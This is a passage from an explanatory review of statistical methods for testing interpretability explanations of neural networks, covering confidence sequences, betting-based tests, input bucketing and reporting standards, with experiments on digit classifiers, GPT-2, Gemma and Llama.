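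*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to this problem. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, and the probability that all the intervals contain the true average is at least 95%. The researcher can therefore stop testing at any time.

A simple way to build intervals that allow testing to stop at any point is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. The interval after n tests gets a share of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 0.05. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after 1,000 tests extends 0.095 on either side of the observed average, compared with 0.043 if the number of tests had been fixed beforehand.

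Asiaee's other method is based on betting. For each possible average error μ, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next error will be above or below μ. If μ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method rules out any μ for which the gambler's money reaches 20 units.

Suppose a researcher wants to rule out an error rate of 10%, and every test passes. With the largest bet the method allows, each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, so reaching 20 times the starting amount takes at least 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method needed 64 tests for a "simplified" network identical to the original, and the simpler method needed 889. If the researcher had fixed the number of tests in advance, 29 passes would have been enough. Being free to stop early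 therefore roughly doubles the number of tests the betting method needs.

The main experiments used a network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways. Each test copied a random selection of the remaining units' values from another image and checked whether the original and simplified networks still gave the same answer. The table shows how often they agreed, and how many tests it took to establish agreement of at least 90% when each unit had a 10% chance of being copied.

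| Simplification | Agreement, 10% copied | Tests needed: betting, simpler method | Agreement, 50% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least variable units | 99.0% | 64; 1,141 | 68.9% |
| Merge units | 98.4% | 93; 1,219 | 55.9% |
| Remove random units | 95.4% | 249; 3,549 | 52.1% |

The choice of interventions mattered more here than the choice of simplification. A simplified network that agreed with the original 99% of the time under mild interventions agreed only 69% of the time under severe ones. An agreement score therefore means little without a description of the interventions used.

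Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on completing a sentence about two people with the right name. Each circuit was a set of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each test restored a circuit's normal activity while the model processed an altered sentence, and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 tests to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875. For a circuit of only three heads, the betting method needed 110. Restoring a few heads is therefore enough to restore most of the behaviour, but these tests don't establish how the heads produce it or whether other parts could do the same.

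A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To correct the average, the researcher then weights each result by its intervention's probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the new one. In Asiaee's experiments this did not save tests. Random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a network with about 55% agreement was below 70%, while sampling guided by earlier failures took 118. To show that a better network had at least 90% agreement, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and guided sampling took 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs. Failures were common in the first network, so guidance had little to add there. It would probably help more when failures are rare. A researcher who wants only to refute an exact explanation needs no weights, since one failure is enough.

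These methods make an estimate more reliable without showing that it measures the right thing. Asiaee acknowledges that an explanation with a precise score can still misdescribe the causal structure.

### Finding where an explanation holds

An intermediate score may mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right about some inputs and wrong about others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a method for telling these cases apart:

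1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. For every pair of inputs, copy the proposed variable's value in both directions and check the results against the explanation.
3. Link the pairs that pass both ways, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

The paper first applies the method to a small language model trained to compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each o is a true-or-false condition. A search for where the model stores the final answer finds a promising location partway through the network, with an IIA of about 78%. The method then splits the inputs by whether o₁ AND o₂ is true. When it is false, the answer equals o₃, so a location that stores only o₃ appears to store the answer.

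We can check this interpretation by calculating the IIA it predicts. If the location stores only o₃, copying it gives the wrong output when o₃ is false in the source and the value of o₁ AND o₂ differs between the two inputs. If the conditions are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, this happens in 3 out of 16 cases, which gives an IIA of 81%, close to the observed figure. The researchers added o₁ AND o₂ to the explanation as a separate variable and repeated the process until they recovered the whole formula.

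In another experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements about people filling containers with liquids and answered a question about one of them. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, but the explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier based on the model's internal features selected new inputs on which 97% of pairs passed and IIA was 98%. With a simpler rule based on position, these figures were 81% and 90%. The method takes a lot of computation, because testing every pair among the 512 sampled prompts requires 261,632 interventions.

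The third experiment looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that represents the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Those high scores are weak evidence because copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so a variable with no effect would also pass. The position experiment is more convincing because its successful group includes several positions, so copying should often change the answer. Researchers who split inputs this way should report how often the explanation predicts a change within each group.

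### What a validity report should state

Readers can judge a validity score only if they know something about how the researchers obtained it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers on the inner workings of neural networks and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Their larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but this evidence is weaker because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles. Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it depends on, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

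The most important assumption in an abstraction is usually the map. A report should say whether the researchers fixed it beforehand or searched for it, what kinds of map they allowed, and how many candidates they tried. Suppose they test 100 candidates that each fail on 10% of interventions. About four will pass 30 tests by luck. Keeping the chance of any false pass below 5% takes 73 tests per candidate.

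*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends repeating an analysis after randomising the network's weights or the data's labels. If the explanation still scores well, the result probably comes from the method rather than the network. This check would expose the flexible maps that found a name-completion algorithm in untrained networks. The paper also recommends publishing code, datasets and thresholds, and first testing methods on networks with known mechanisms, such as those compiled by Tracr.

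Researchers should also report which variables their interventions changed, how many at once, over what values and how often. They should list the variables the explanation leaves out, and identify which of these the tests disturbed and which they exempted. They should give both the average error, with a confidence interval, and the worst error found, since a low average can hide a severe failure.

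For the backup path example, a report on 100 tests might contain these entries:

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Map | Matches x, m and y to the variables of the same names; values unchanged; fixed before testing |
| Interventions | Every test sets m to 0 or 1 at random; half also randomise a and b |
| Variables left out | a and b; no exemptions |
| Average error | 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.20 |
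| Worst error found | 1, when m = 0, a = 1 and b = 0 |

If the researchers had left a and b at 0 in every test, both errors would have been 0. The reader could then tell only from the entry for interventions that nobody had checked whether a and b matter.
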